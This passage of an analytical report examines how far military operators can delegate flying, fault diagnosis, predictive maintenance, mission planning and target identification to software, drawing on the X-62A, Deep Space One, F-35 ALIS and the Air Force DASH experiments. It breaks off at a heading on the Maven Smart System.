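Most of what the public knows about computers in air combat comes from the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so software can fly it with safety pilots aboard. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 and manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 in 2023. In late 2025, according to Defense One (2026), the software responded to a simulated missile warning and evaded the missile while the pilot did nothing. Evading a missile resembles avoiding the ground because the goal is clear and the manoeuvre lasts seconds.

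The tests have since become more demanding. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that in 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of crewed jets in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that the AI can do this "reliably". But even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as about 10%, and a crew playing a target is not trying to survive. The engineers had installed the agent and finished ground tests within three months, which is impressively fast, but each new agent starts without a flight record.

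The Air Force is now widening these trials. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that more F-16s adapted for AI agents have begun flying with pilots on board. The Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters as wingmen. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril have been flying since 2025, and up to six designs could go forward in the next round, according to *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026).

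An uncrewed wingman has to fly itself, since the pilot of the crewed fighter is too busy to steer a second aircraft. Taking off, holding formation and landing resemble functions that the Reaper and F-16 already perform. Running the mission means deciding where to search, when to switch on a radar that might reveal the aircraft's position, and whether to leave the formation to chase a contact. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, an approach that the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 so that programmers could improve the software without replacing the aircraft. The separation is also useful for delegation, because a pilot might trust a wingman to stay 500 metres away after a few hundred hours of flight, but those hours would be no reason to trust its choice of when to use the radar.

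## Can operators delegate fault diagnosis?

An aircraft that flies itself may still need a person to notice when part of it stops working. Suppose a Reaper's oil pressure falls in flight. Someone has to detect the abnormal reading and find its cause, which could be a leak, a worn pump or a bad sensor. They may also have to predict how long the engine will keep running and then choose a response, such as landing at a nearer airfield. These four tasks usually get harder in that order. Detecting a low reading takes one sensor and a limit, but choosing a response means weighing the likely cause, how long the engine will last and the value of the mission.

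In 2012, the Defense Science Board judged that fault detection was proven in research but underused. It expected software to detect faults and recover from them faster than people could, and to free operators from watching diagnostic displays. Its main evidence came from a spacecraft and a small-scale fighter.

### Reasoning from a model

In model-based diagnosis, engineers describe how each part behaves when it works and when it fails. A program then searches for the combination of working and failed parts that best explains the sensor readings.

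Suppose a fuel valve has a flow sensor and a pressure sensor downstream of it. When the computer commands the valve to open, both sensors should detect fuel. The valve sticks closed 1 time in 1,000, the flow sensor is wrong 1 time in 200, and the pressure sensor is wrong 1 time in 500. If these failures are independent, the program can multiply their probabilities to rank the explanations for unexpected readings.

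| Readings | Explanation | Approximate chance |
|---|---|---|
| No flow, normal pressure | Flow sensor wrong | 1 in 200 |
| No flow, normal pressure | Valve stuck and pressure sensor wrong | 1 in 500,000 |
| No flow, no pressure | Valve stuck | 1 in 1,000 |
| No flow, no pressure | Both sensors wrong | 1 in 100,000 |

If only the flow reading is missing, a bad flow sensor is about 2,500 times as likely as the alternative. If both readings are missing, a stuck valve is about 100 times as likely as two bad sensors.

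A program can't check every combination of part states in a large system, because 100 parts with four possible states each have about 10^60 combinations. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how NASA's diagnosis program, Livingstone, narrowed the search. If the flow sensor reads zero, for example, the valve can't be open and the sensor also working, so the program can discard every combination that includes both. It tries the remaining combinations starting with the most likely.

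Livingstone's models used broad categories such as high, low and normal. This made them quick to write, but a slowly weakening pump would appear normal until its reading crossed into another category. Each part also had an "unknown" failure state that was compatible with any behaviour. The program could therefore conclude that a part had failed in a way no engineer had foreseen, but not determine how to repair it.

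The method can give badly wrong diagnoses when failures share a cause. Suppose the two sensors share a power supply that fails 1 time in 500, and the engineers left it out of the model. When both readings disappear, a failed supply is twice as likely as a stuck valve, but the program still reports a stuck valve. The Defense Science Board's favourable verdict covered only independent faults in fully modelled systems. Battle damage often causes linked faults, since one fragment can cut both a fuel line and the wires to the sensors that monitor it.

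### Deep Space One

In May 1999 NASA used the program Livingstone to help run a spacecraft, Deep Space One. Livingstone was part of a package called Remote Agent, along with a program that made plans and another that carried them out. After each command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with its model's predictions. If they differed, it looked for the most likely cause and the easiest repair, such as resending the command or resetting a device.

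Remote Agent had to check each repair against everything else the spacecraft was doing, because even a simple repair could have side effects. For example, the mechanisms that pointed the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine would briefly interrupt control of the panels.

Engineers tested Remote Agent with simulated faults. On the first run it dealt with a failed camera switch and made a new plan, but the next morning it did not turn off the engine when expected. Two parts of the plan-execution program were each waiting for the other. This timing error had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Engineers found the cause that day, and on 21 May they ran a shorter test with three more simulated failures. During that test, a missing sensor message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but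 this did no harm.

Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives. But even if the software handled all four simulated failures correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as about 50%. The two unplanned faults are more informative, because both arose in the software and data on which the diagnosis depended, and Remote Agent resolved neither. The Defense Science Board cited Deep Space One as an example of software that detects errors in its own execution as well as damage to hardware. The flight supports the claim about hardware damage much better than the claim about execution errors.

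According to Tech Briefs, the version of Livingstone on Deep Space One tracked only one explanation at a time. Its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several and can revise an earlier diagnosis when new readings arrive. In the fuel valve case, it could keep two bad sensors as a possible explanation until a later reading ruled that out. It would still miss the shared power supply if nobody had included it in the model.

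### Recovering without a diagnosis

The board's other example came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In April 2008 a small-scale F/A-18 lost most of its right wing in a planned test. DARPA (2008) reports that the aircraft recovered within seconds, regained most of its normal handling over the next few minutes and landed itself.

The software did not need to work out what had broken. According to the contractor, Rockwell Collins (2008), one method regained control by managing the attitude of the whole aircraft. Another compared how the aircraft was flying with how it should fly. If a command that normally rolls the aircraft at 20 degrees a second rolls it at only 10, the autopilot can double the command, whether the cause is a missing wing tip or a jammed control surface.

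Software can therefore sometimes choose a good response without finding the cause. This works in flight control because a wrong correction shows up almost immediately as a larger error, and the autopilot can try again. An oil leak gives no such feedback, because the engine may run normally until shortly before it fails.

In later tests, engineers inflicted increasingly severe damage on the small-scale aircraft, and it remained controllable each time, according to FlightGlobal's *Rockwell ready to fly damage tolerant control*. These tests are good evidence that the software can control a damaged aircraft, but the engineers chose the damage, and an enemy missile could cause kinds they did not test. Even so, a drone that has lost a wing will almost certainly crash without the software.

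### Learning what normal looks like

Writing a model of every part takes a lot of work, so engineers can instead use anomaly detection, in which a program learns how healthy equipment behaves. For an engine, the program might learn to predict vibration from speed, temperature and altitude. It raises an alarm when the measured vibration differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold.

The program needs no examples of faults, so it can detect kinds that nobody has seen before, but it can't name them. It will also flag harmless new conditions, such as an engine's first flight in desert heat. If a pump was already wearing out during training, the program may treat the wear as normal.

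The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose the differences between measured and predicted vibration in healthy engines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a fault adds 3 units to the difference.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per 100,000 healthy checks | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | about 2,300 | 16% |
| 3 units | about 135 | 50% |
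| 4 units | about 3 | 84% |

Engineers need better sensors, better predictions or more readings to reduce both kinds of error at once. At a threshold of 1.5 units, the program misses about 7% of faults and flags about 7% of healthy readings. If it averages four independent readings first, both rates fall to about 0.1%. Successive readings from one flight tend to share errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Waiting for more readings also delays the warning, which hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks but could be fatal if an engine is about to break up.

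### False alarms on the F-35

The F-35 fighter is a large test of automated diagnosis in service. Its designers wanted the single-engine aircraft to be as dependable as a twin-engine one, and early plans for its health monitoring included eliminating false alarms. The aircraft's data go to a ground system called ALIS, which helps identify faults and tracks the remaining life of critical parts.

False alarms became a serious problem. Michael Turner, who chaired a congressional panel on military aircraft, told a hearing in April 2015 that ALIS had an 80% false-positive rate. Turner had learned this on a visit to an F-35 base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*. The Navy's head of acquisition agreed that false positives were a concern.

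The 80% figure is second-hand, and Turner didn't define it. It probably means that four alarms in five were false, since a system that flagged 80% of healthy parts would be useless. Because faults are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce that high a proportion of false alarms.

The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* reports that a software patch helped filter out false alarms. But DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that technicians still remove some parts that work when a repair shop tests them. Such removals are weak evidence of false alarms, because a loose connection may fail in the cold and vibration of flight but work on a test bench. The technician may also have removed the wrong part after a correct alarm.

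Between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, the average flying time between part removals rose by 15% to 20% on all three versions of the F-35. Better diagnosis could explain some of this improvement, but so could longer-lasting parts. Repair times improved little, and technicians still took nearly twice the allowed time or more to fix failures that kept an aircraft from a mission.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because the monitoring system leaves no record of them. Pilots sometimes have to restart the F-35's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, found that ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically and that pilots have tended to underreport them. Official reliability figures therefore overstate the mission systems' stability. DOT&E recommended, as in earlier years, that the aircraft's health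 monitoring detect and record the restarts.

Operators also need to plan for losing the diagnostic software. In August 2023 one unit disconnected its ALIS server and maintained four aircraft for six flying days using only ruggedised laptops, which lacked some of the usual applications and data. DOT&E reports that technicians found the contractor's instructions useful but incomplete. The trial showed that technicians could manage an interruption they had time to prepare for, but an unexpected one in wartime would be harder.

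The F-35's falling availability is poor evidence against automated diagnosis. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on software delays, scarce parts and corrosion. Perfect diagnosis would not have supplied more parts, though it could have stopped technicians from using some unnecessarily.

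### Predicting failures

Militaries also want software to predict failures so that technicians can replace parts before they break, an approach called predictive maintenance. The savings depend on how much cheaper a planned replacement is than a breakdown, and on how many healthy parts the software flags for replacement.

Suppose a fleet has 100 pump failures a year, each costing $50,000, and a planned replacement costs $10,000. If software predicts 70 of the failures, the planned replacements save $2.8 million. If it also recommends replacing 100 pumps that would have lasted, those replacements cost $1 million and reduce the net saving to $1.8 million. The saving falls to zero at 280 needless replacements, which means 80% of the predictions are wrong.

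A cheap inspection changes this result. If a technician can reliably tell whether a pump is wearing out with a $500 inspection, 280 wrong predictions cost $140,000 instead of $2.8 million. Inspection is even more valuable when spare parts are scarce, because a needless replacement may ground another aircraft.

Prediction also depends on accurate maintenance records. If a pump has run for 600 hours but its record shows 300, the software will overestimate its remaining life. DOT&E found inconsistent, inaccurate and missing data throughout ALIS, including in its records of how much life parts have left. A better prediction program would not correct those records. Some failures, such as a circuit board destroyed by a power surge, are unrelated to age, so software cannot predict them from records of past use.

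Savings from predictive maintenance are hard to verify. Once a technician replaces a pump, nobody can observe when it would have failed, and a pump that passes a bench test today might still have broken next week. Engineers can dismantle the removed pumps and measure the wear, or run some of them to failure on a test stand. Without these checks, a program that flagged every old pump for replacement could appear to have prevented many breakdowns.

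### Faults that nobody modelled

The Defense Science Board wanted research on diagnosis with incomplete models. Large language models offer one approach, because they can process manuals and technicians' notes and suggest causes that the designers of a diagnosis program left out. In the valve example, a language model might suggest checking whether the two sensors share a power supply. Such suggestions are useful even if they are often wrong, provided a technician can check each one in a few minutes.

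Before operators could delegate the diagnosis itself, testers would need to measure the program's success rate, including on new kinds of fault. Suppose a learned program chooses among 20 known faults and is right 99% of the time. If 5% of faults in service are of other kinds and the program cannot answer "none of these", its success rate falls to about 94%, because it gets every new fault wrong. Those may be the faults technicians most need help with. To measure performance on new faults, testers have to leave whole types of fault out of the training data. Holding back a random selection of cases would only test the program on types of fault it was trained on.

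Maintenance records are also unreliable for scoring a diagnostic program. Suppose 20% of the parts that technicians removed were healthy. A program that copied the technicians perfectly would agree with every record but identify a failed part only 80% of the time. Testers therefore need cases in which a repair shop confirmed the fault, or equipment they have broken on purpose.

### What technicians should confirm

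The Defense Science Board's verdict is correct for equipment monitoring and for diagnosing single faults in well-modelled parts. It was too optimistic if it meant that the services only had to install the software. The F-35 has had automated health monitoring throughout its service, but false alarms and poor records have limited the system's value.

| Task | What operators can delegate | What a person should still do |
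|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | Continuous monitoring, once testers have measured misses and false alarms | Investigate alarms and report faults that the software missed |
| Finding the cause | Ranking the possible causes | Test the suspected part before removing it, and take over if no known fault fits |
| Predicting a failure | Choosing which parts to inspect first | Inspect a part before replacing it early |
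| Choosing a response | Rapid flight corrections and harmless steps, such as repeating a command | Approve steps that are hard to undo, such as shutting down an engine, if there is time |

A task's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether operators can delegate it. Choosing a response is the hardest task in general, but software can repeat a valve command without being sure the valve is stuck. If fuel then flows, the repair has worked. But removing the valve on the same evidence could ground the aircraft for days without fixing the real fault.

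A technician can't confirm a fault on a drone that has lost its data link, so the designers have to decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be before the software abandons the mission. If a Reaper's oil pressure is falling, turning back early may be sensible even if the sensor is probably at fault, because a wasted flight costs much less than a lost aircraft. Shutting down its only engine would require far stronger evidence.

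## Can operators delegate planning?

Military plans can have hundreds of steps that depend on one another, and an early mistake may not show until hours later. In 2012, the Defense Science Board listed mission planning among the functions that researchers had proven but the services underused. Software has since become far better at producing plans, and the US Air Force has compared it with its own staff, but it is harder to find out whether the plans would work.

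### How automated planning works

A classical planning program needs a formal description of the world. The state is everything that matters at one moment, such as where an aircraft is and how much fuel it has. Actions change the state, and constraints limit when each action is possible. The goal is the state to reach. The Defense Science Board defines planning as computing the actions that lead from the current state to the goal, and equates such a plan with a military course of action.

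Suppose an aircraft has to photograph a target and return to base. Its tank holds 8 units of fuel. A tanker circles halfway between the base and the target, and each leg between the tanker and either one uses 3 units. The aircraft can fly a leg only if it has enough fuel, and it can refuel only at the tanker.

A planner that searches through the possible actions will find that the aircraft must refuel twice on the 12-unit round trip. If the aircraft refuels only on the way out, it gets back to the tanker with 2 units and needs 3 to reach base. If it refuels only on the way back, it reaches the target with 2 units and can't get to the tanker.

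| Action | Location afterwards | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Base | 8 |
| Fly to the tanker | Tanker | 5 |
| Refuel | Tanker | 8 |
| Fly to the target | Target | 5 |
| Take the photograph | Target | 5 |
| Fly to the tanker | Tanker | 2 |
| Refuel | Tanker | 8 |
| Fly to base | Base | 5 |

This problem has only 54 possible states (three locations, nine fuel levels, and the photograph taken or not). Ten such aircraft together have about 2 × 10^17 states, too many to search one by one. Planning programs therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. By 2012, according to the Defense Science Board, they could find near-optimal plans with thousands of actions. Engineers had used them to schedule repairs on Hong Kong's subway and to find fuel-saving routes for the Air Force's non-combat flights.

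A correctly written classical planner returns only valid plans, in which the model allows every step and the last step reaches the goal. But a valid plan can still fail if the real world differs from the model. For example, if an enemy fighter chases the tanker away while the aircraft is over the target, the aircraft reaches the refueling point 3 units from base with fuel for only 2, so it is lost.

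The goals given to a planning program can also be wrong. The board found that users could not always state their objectives precisely enough for a program to optimise them, and that they did not want to edit a formal model to get a different answer. For example, a commander may ask for the fastest plan but reject it because it sends every aircraft through the same valley, a concern the commander already had but nobody had put in the model.

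### Language models as planners

Large language models can plan without a hand-built model of the world. An officer can describe the situation in ordinary words and get a plan back, but the plan may include an impossible step, such as flying a leg without enough fuel.

Until recently, language models failed at planning so often that many researchers concluded they could not plan at all. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) overturned that conclusion. It tested models on 360 new problems of eight types, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the problems, and the best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20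 and GPT-5 solved 205. Companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what language models can do now.

Scores varied widely between types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while the best classical planner for that type solved 38. But Gemini solved 16 of the 45 problems in which several planetary rovers divide up the work of taking samples and sending back data, compared with 34 for the best classical planner. Of the eight types, the rover problems are the most similar to planning for a group of drones. On package delivery, which resembles military supply, Gemini solved 30 problems and the best classical planner solved 33.

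Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that "truck" might become "xqv7". This makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped only from 245 to 231, but GPT-5's dropped from 205 to 152. Some models therefore rely partly on what words usually mean, which could be a weakness in a headquarters that uses many code names and acronyms.

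When a classical planner can't solve a problem in time, it usually returns nothing, so the officer knows to plan by hand, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks finished but contains an impossible step. An officer who delegated planning to Gemini 3.1 Pro without checking its plans would have no usable plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and might not realise it.

### Adding a checker

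A checking program steps through a plan and tests whether each action is possible. If a language model left out the first refuelling in the example, the checker would reject the plan at the flight back from the target, which needs 3 units of fuel when only 2 are left. The language model can then try again. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so it takes little time even for long plans.

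Engineers can also have the language model write the formal description of a problem and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses this approach (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning problems). With GPT-5.4, the combination solved every problem in three of four test sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than the model alone. Adding the planner raised the score of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, from 77% to 92%, but gained almost nothing for Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved 97% alone. These tests come from the PlanBench collection. Near-perfect scores on it are weak evidence about large operations, because its block-stacking problems involve at most five blocks, compared with up to 477 in those of Corrêa and colleagues.

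In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a language model writes a program that solves a whole class of planning problems. The program chooses from a computed list of the actions possible in each state, so it can't take an impossible step. This approach suits a staff that faces the same kind of problem every day, because engineers can test the program once and reuse it.

With all these methods, the risk is that the formal description is wrong. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test of how well language models turn plain language into such descriptions, using a planner to verify that the result can be executed. This check is necessary, but a description can pass it and still be wrong. If an officer notes that the tanker leaves at noon and the language model omits this, a plan to refuel at one o'clock will pass the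 check. A person has to check the description against the situation, or at least check the facts that would ruin the plan if they were wrong.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spend up to two weeks writing tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons during an operation. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated war. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each DASH covers one of them.

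The first, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking or rescuing it, are possible, permissible and desirable. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Henley (2025) reports in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that decisions took a seventh of the time, that the software produced three times as many valid answers, and that its errors were on par with human error. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because the battle managers always worked unaided first, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

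The DASH 2 experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. The software recommended weapon systems in under ten seconds, Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was again on par with people's, and a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

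Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of its plans were viable. In an example quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

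Matching the accuracy of the people in DASH 2 was also a low standard. The problems involved Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

In September 2025, DASH 3 required software to produce whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Seven teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

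### How strong is the 97% figure?

The gap of 49 percentage points is large enough to show that software can produce acceptable plans for unfamiliar problems much faster than people under pressure. But several features of the experiment favored the software.

The people were deliberately made to work outside their training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had put them under stress and given them an hour to solve problems beyond their normal work (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how trained planners perform in their ordinary jobs.

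People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, but the company that made the best tool reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The 97% therefore measures both the program and its developers' preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever new intelligence arrived.

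Henley gives a viability figure only for the best tool, and picking the best tool after seeing the scores inflates its result. If seven tools each produced viable plans 90% of the time and were each judged on 30 plans, the highest score would average about 97% through luck alone. Luck can't explain the lead over 48%, but it could easily make a tool that fails once in ten plans look like one that fails once in 30. Running the winner again on new problems would settle this.

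Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 was one that failed to account for cloud. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. This tested whether a plan could cope with losing a runway, but not whether the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. The 97% is therefore little evidence that anyone had fixed the earlier problem.

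The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who the judges were, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from software. No aircraft flew the plans, and the published results cover whether a plan looked workable, not whether it would have achieved its aim. A plan judged viable can still be much worse than one a good planner would have made. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not perfect.

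The number of plans is misleading too. In DASH 2, the 6,000 solutions cover only 20 problems, about 300 each, and a program that misunderstands a problem will probably get many of its 300 solutions wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between solutions to the same problem is 0.5, the 6,000 provide about as much information as 40 independent solutions. If the program gets each problem either entirely right or entirely wrong, they provide only as much information as 20. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

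The jump from 70% to over 90% is good evidence that the errors had a common cause, because one fix would have removed at least two-thirds of them. Developers can improve software with one large flaw more easily than software with a hundred small ones, but until someone finds the flaw, operators will see it in plan after plan, and asking the program for more options won't help. The improved figure is also a calculation about problems the developers had already seen.

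Ohlund accepted much of this. He told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in developing a plan that a force can execute. If each step were 97% reliable, failures were independent and nobody caught them, about 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without a failure.

### Linking the tools together

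In May 2026, the Air Force began to link the three functions from the 2025 experiments in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for it, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* explains that each simulation combined tools from different companies, and that the tools exchanged data through software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

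Getting rival companies' programs to work together within two weeks is an engineering achievement. Linking them also creates a new way to fail, because if the first tool recommends the wrong target, the third will plan an attack on it. On the same assumptions as before, three tools that are each 90% reliable would give a sound result 73% of the time. Testers therefore need to score the whole chain as well as each tool.

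The published results of MASH are about speed. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tool, it finished five or six. But the team had also had a week's practice by then, and the developers had been improving the tools throughout. Operators served as expert evaluators of the software's reasoning while the developers sat directly behind them, which is a good way to improve a product quickly but isn't an independent test. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way.

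Another DASH followed in July 2026. Its task, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, was to build tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. The scenario was harder than before in at least one respect, because the rules of engagement changed while the battle managers were working. Ohlund said that the experiment focused on game theory and that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Software measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but the article gives no accuracy figures. The public evidence on how often these tools are wrong still comes mainly from 2025.

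### Generating, checking and choosing

Operators can already delegate generating options, provided that somebody checks them. A bad option costs little if a checker rejects it, and software may suggest something the staff would have missed. One battle manager in DASH 2 said that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The main danger is that every option on the list shares the same blind spot, so a staff should sometimes make its own plan before looking at the software's. (People also tend to accept what a machine recommends, which makes a poor list worse.)

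Once software can generate thousands of plans, checking them becomes the bottleneck. An officer who spent one minute on each of 300 solutions to a single problem would need five hours. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their solutions, so an officer would look at only the first few. The officer therefore needs the top-ranked plans to be valid, but the official accounts don't report how often they are.

Conventional software can do much of the checking. Many checks have definite answers, such as whether the fuel is sufficient, whether the weapon is in range and whether two aircraft need the same tanker at the same time. Given the cloud forecast, a simple rule could have rejected the infrared weapon. These checks are good candidates for full delegation because engineers can test them or even prove them correct, and a computer won't skip one out of fatigue. People should concentrate on questions that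 no rule covers, such as whether the enemy will really leave the bridge undefended.

Choosing between valid plans depends on what the commander wants. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of destroying a target and an expected loss of two aircraft, while another has a 60% chance and an expected loss of none. Software can estimate these figures, though the estimates may be poor. It can't work out how many aircrew are worth losing to destroy the target without being given that number, and most commanders would be reluctant to give one in advance.

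Legal authority also limits what the software can decide. In Henley's account of MASH, Ohlund explained that an air battle manager may not order an operation in space or cyberspace, and can only prepare options for a commander who may. The same limit applies to software the battle manager uses. The objection to delegating mostly doesn't apply to routine work. If several supply routes are safe and only speed matters, an officer can save time by letting the computer choose.

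### Replanning under attack

A plan made the night before may be out of date by morning, so the software has to detect changes and respond to them. In the refuelling example, detection matters as much as planning. If the software detects the tanker's departure while the aircraft is still over the target, the aircraft has 5 units of fuel and could divert to an emergency airfield 4 units away. If the software detects it only when the aircraft reaches the tanker's position, 2 units remain and there may be no workable plan. The software therefore has to monitor the facts the plan depends on, even when the plan seems to be going well.

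The Defense Science Board asked whether a program that replans should aim for the best new plan or the one closest to the old. Moving a tanker might save one aircraft ten minutes but leave six others short of fuel. People who have already briefed their crews on the old plan need time to absorb a new one, and if the data link is down, some will not receive it. A plan that changes two flights may therefore be preferable to a slightly better one that changes forty.

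The Air Force tested replanning in a separate experiment in November 2025, using tools closer to being fielded. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* reports that the organisers added threats, bad weather, closed air bases and shortages of aircraft and weapons. These conditions test a replanner much better than a fixed problem with an hour to solve it. According to the squadron's commander, the tools let people quickly create new courses of action when the situation changed. He gave no error rates, so the experiment shows that the tools can help, but not how far to rely on them.

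Testing plans against a thinking enemy is harder still. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames, even for American forces. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both sides, which would allow far more practice battles than human players could manage. But if similar software plays both sides, the two may share assumptions, and a plan that beats the simulated enemy may fail against a real enemy that doesn't fit those assumptions. Niewood also warned that adversaries may think differently.

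For now, operators have good reason to delegate replanning only within limits they set before the mission. They could let an aircraft that has lost its link avoid a storm, skip a photograph or divert to an approved airfield, each with a trigger that engineers can test. When the link works and there are minutes to spare, the software can propose a larger change for a person to approve. Delegation is difficult when the old plan has clearly failed, nobody can reach the aircraft and none of the approved responses fits. Commanders can make these cases rarer by approving more responses in advance, but an enemy will look for situations those responses don't cover.

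## Can operators delegate judging a situation and identifying targets?

A planning program starts from facts such as "this building is an enemy headquarters". Someone has to establish those facts first, and certifying software to do this is harder than certifying software to land an aircraft. An enemy hides real missile launchers and puts out dummies, while nobody disguises the runway from a landing aircraft. Testers may also never find out whether the driver of a destroyed truck was a fighter, whereas they can see at once whether a landing succeeded. A wrong identification can also kill people who had no part in the war.

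Records of how accurately software identifies targets are distorted when nobody establishes what many of the objects it labeled really were. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as hostile and 900 as harmless, and a military strikes the 100. Investigators might later establish what 30 of them were, but nobody checks the 900, so any hostile vehicles among them go uncounted. Sometimes there isn't even a record of how often the software was used. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

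### From detecting an object to using force

Identifying a target involves several judgements, and each has its own standard of correctness.

| Step | Example | What makes the answer correct | How testers can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something is parked under the trees | An object is there | Park vehicles on a test range |
| Classify | It is a missile launcher | It is that kind of object | Add decoys and camouflage to the range |
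| Establish status | The building beside it is a barracks | The enemy's forces use it on the day of the strike | Obtain recent evidence about the site |
| Infer intent | The launcher's crew is about to fire | The crew means to fire | Often impossible, especially after a strike |
| Recommend force | Strike now, with a missile | The strike is lawful and worth its risks | Ask experts, who may disagree |

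In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that recognition worked for well-specified objects in good conditions. This finding covers only the first two steps in the table, where the answer is usually visible in the image. Later steps depend less on the image. For example, a perfect classifier would label a school as a building but would not show whether soldiers had moved in.

Intent is harder to judge because it concerns what someone is going to do. An aircraft heading for a ship may be attacking, lost or on a scheduled flight. If the ship shoots it down, nobody can observe what it would have done next. The wreckage may still show whose it was, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

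### What the Maven Smart System does

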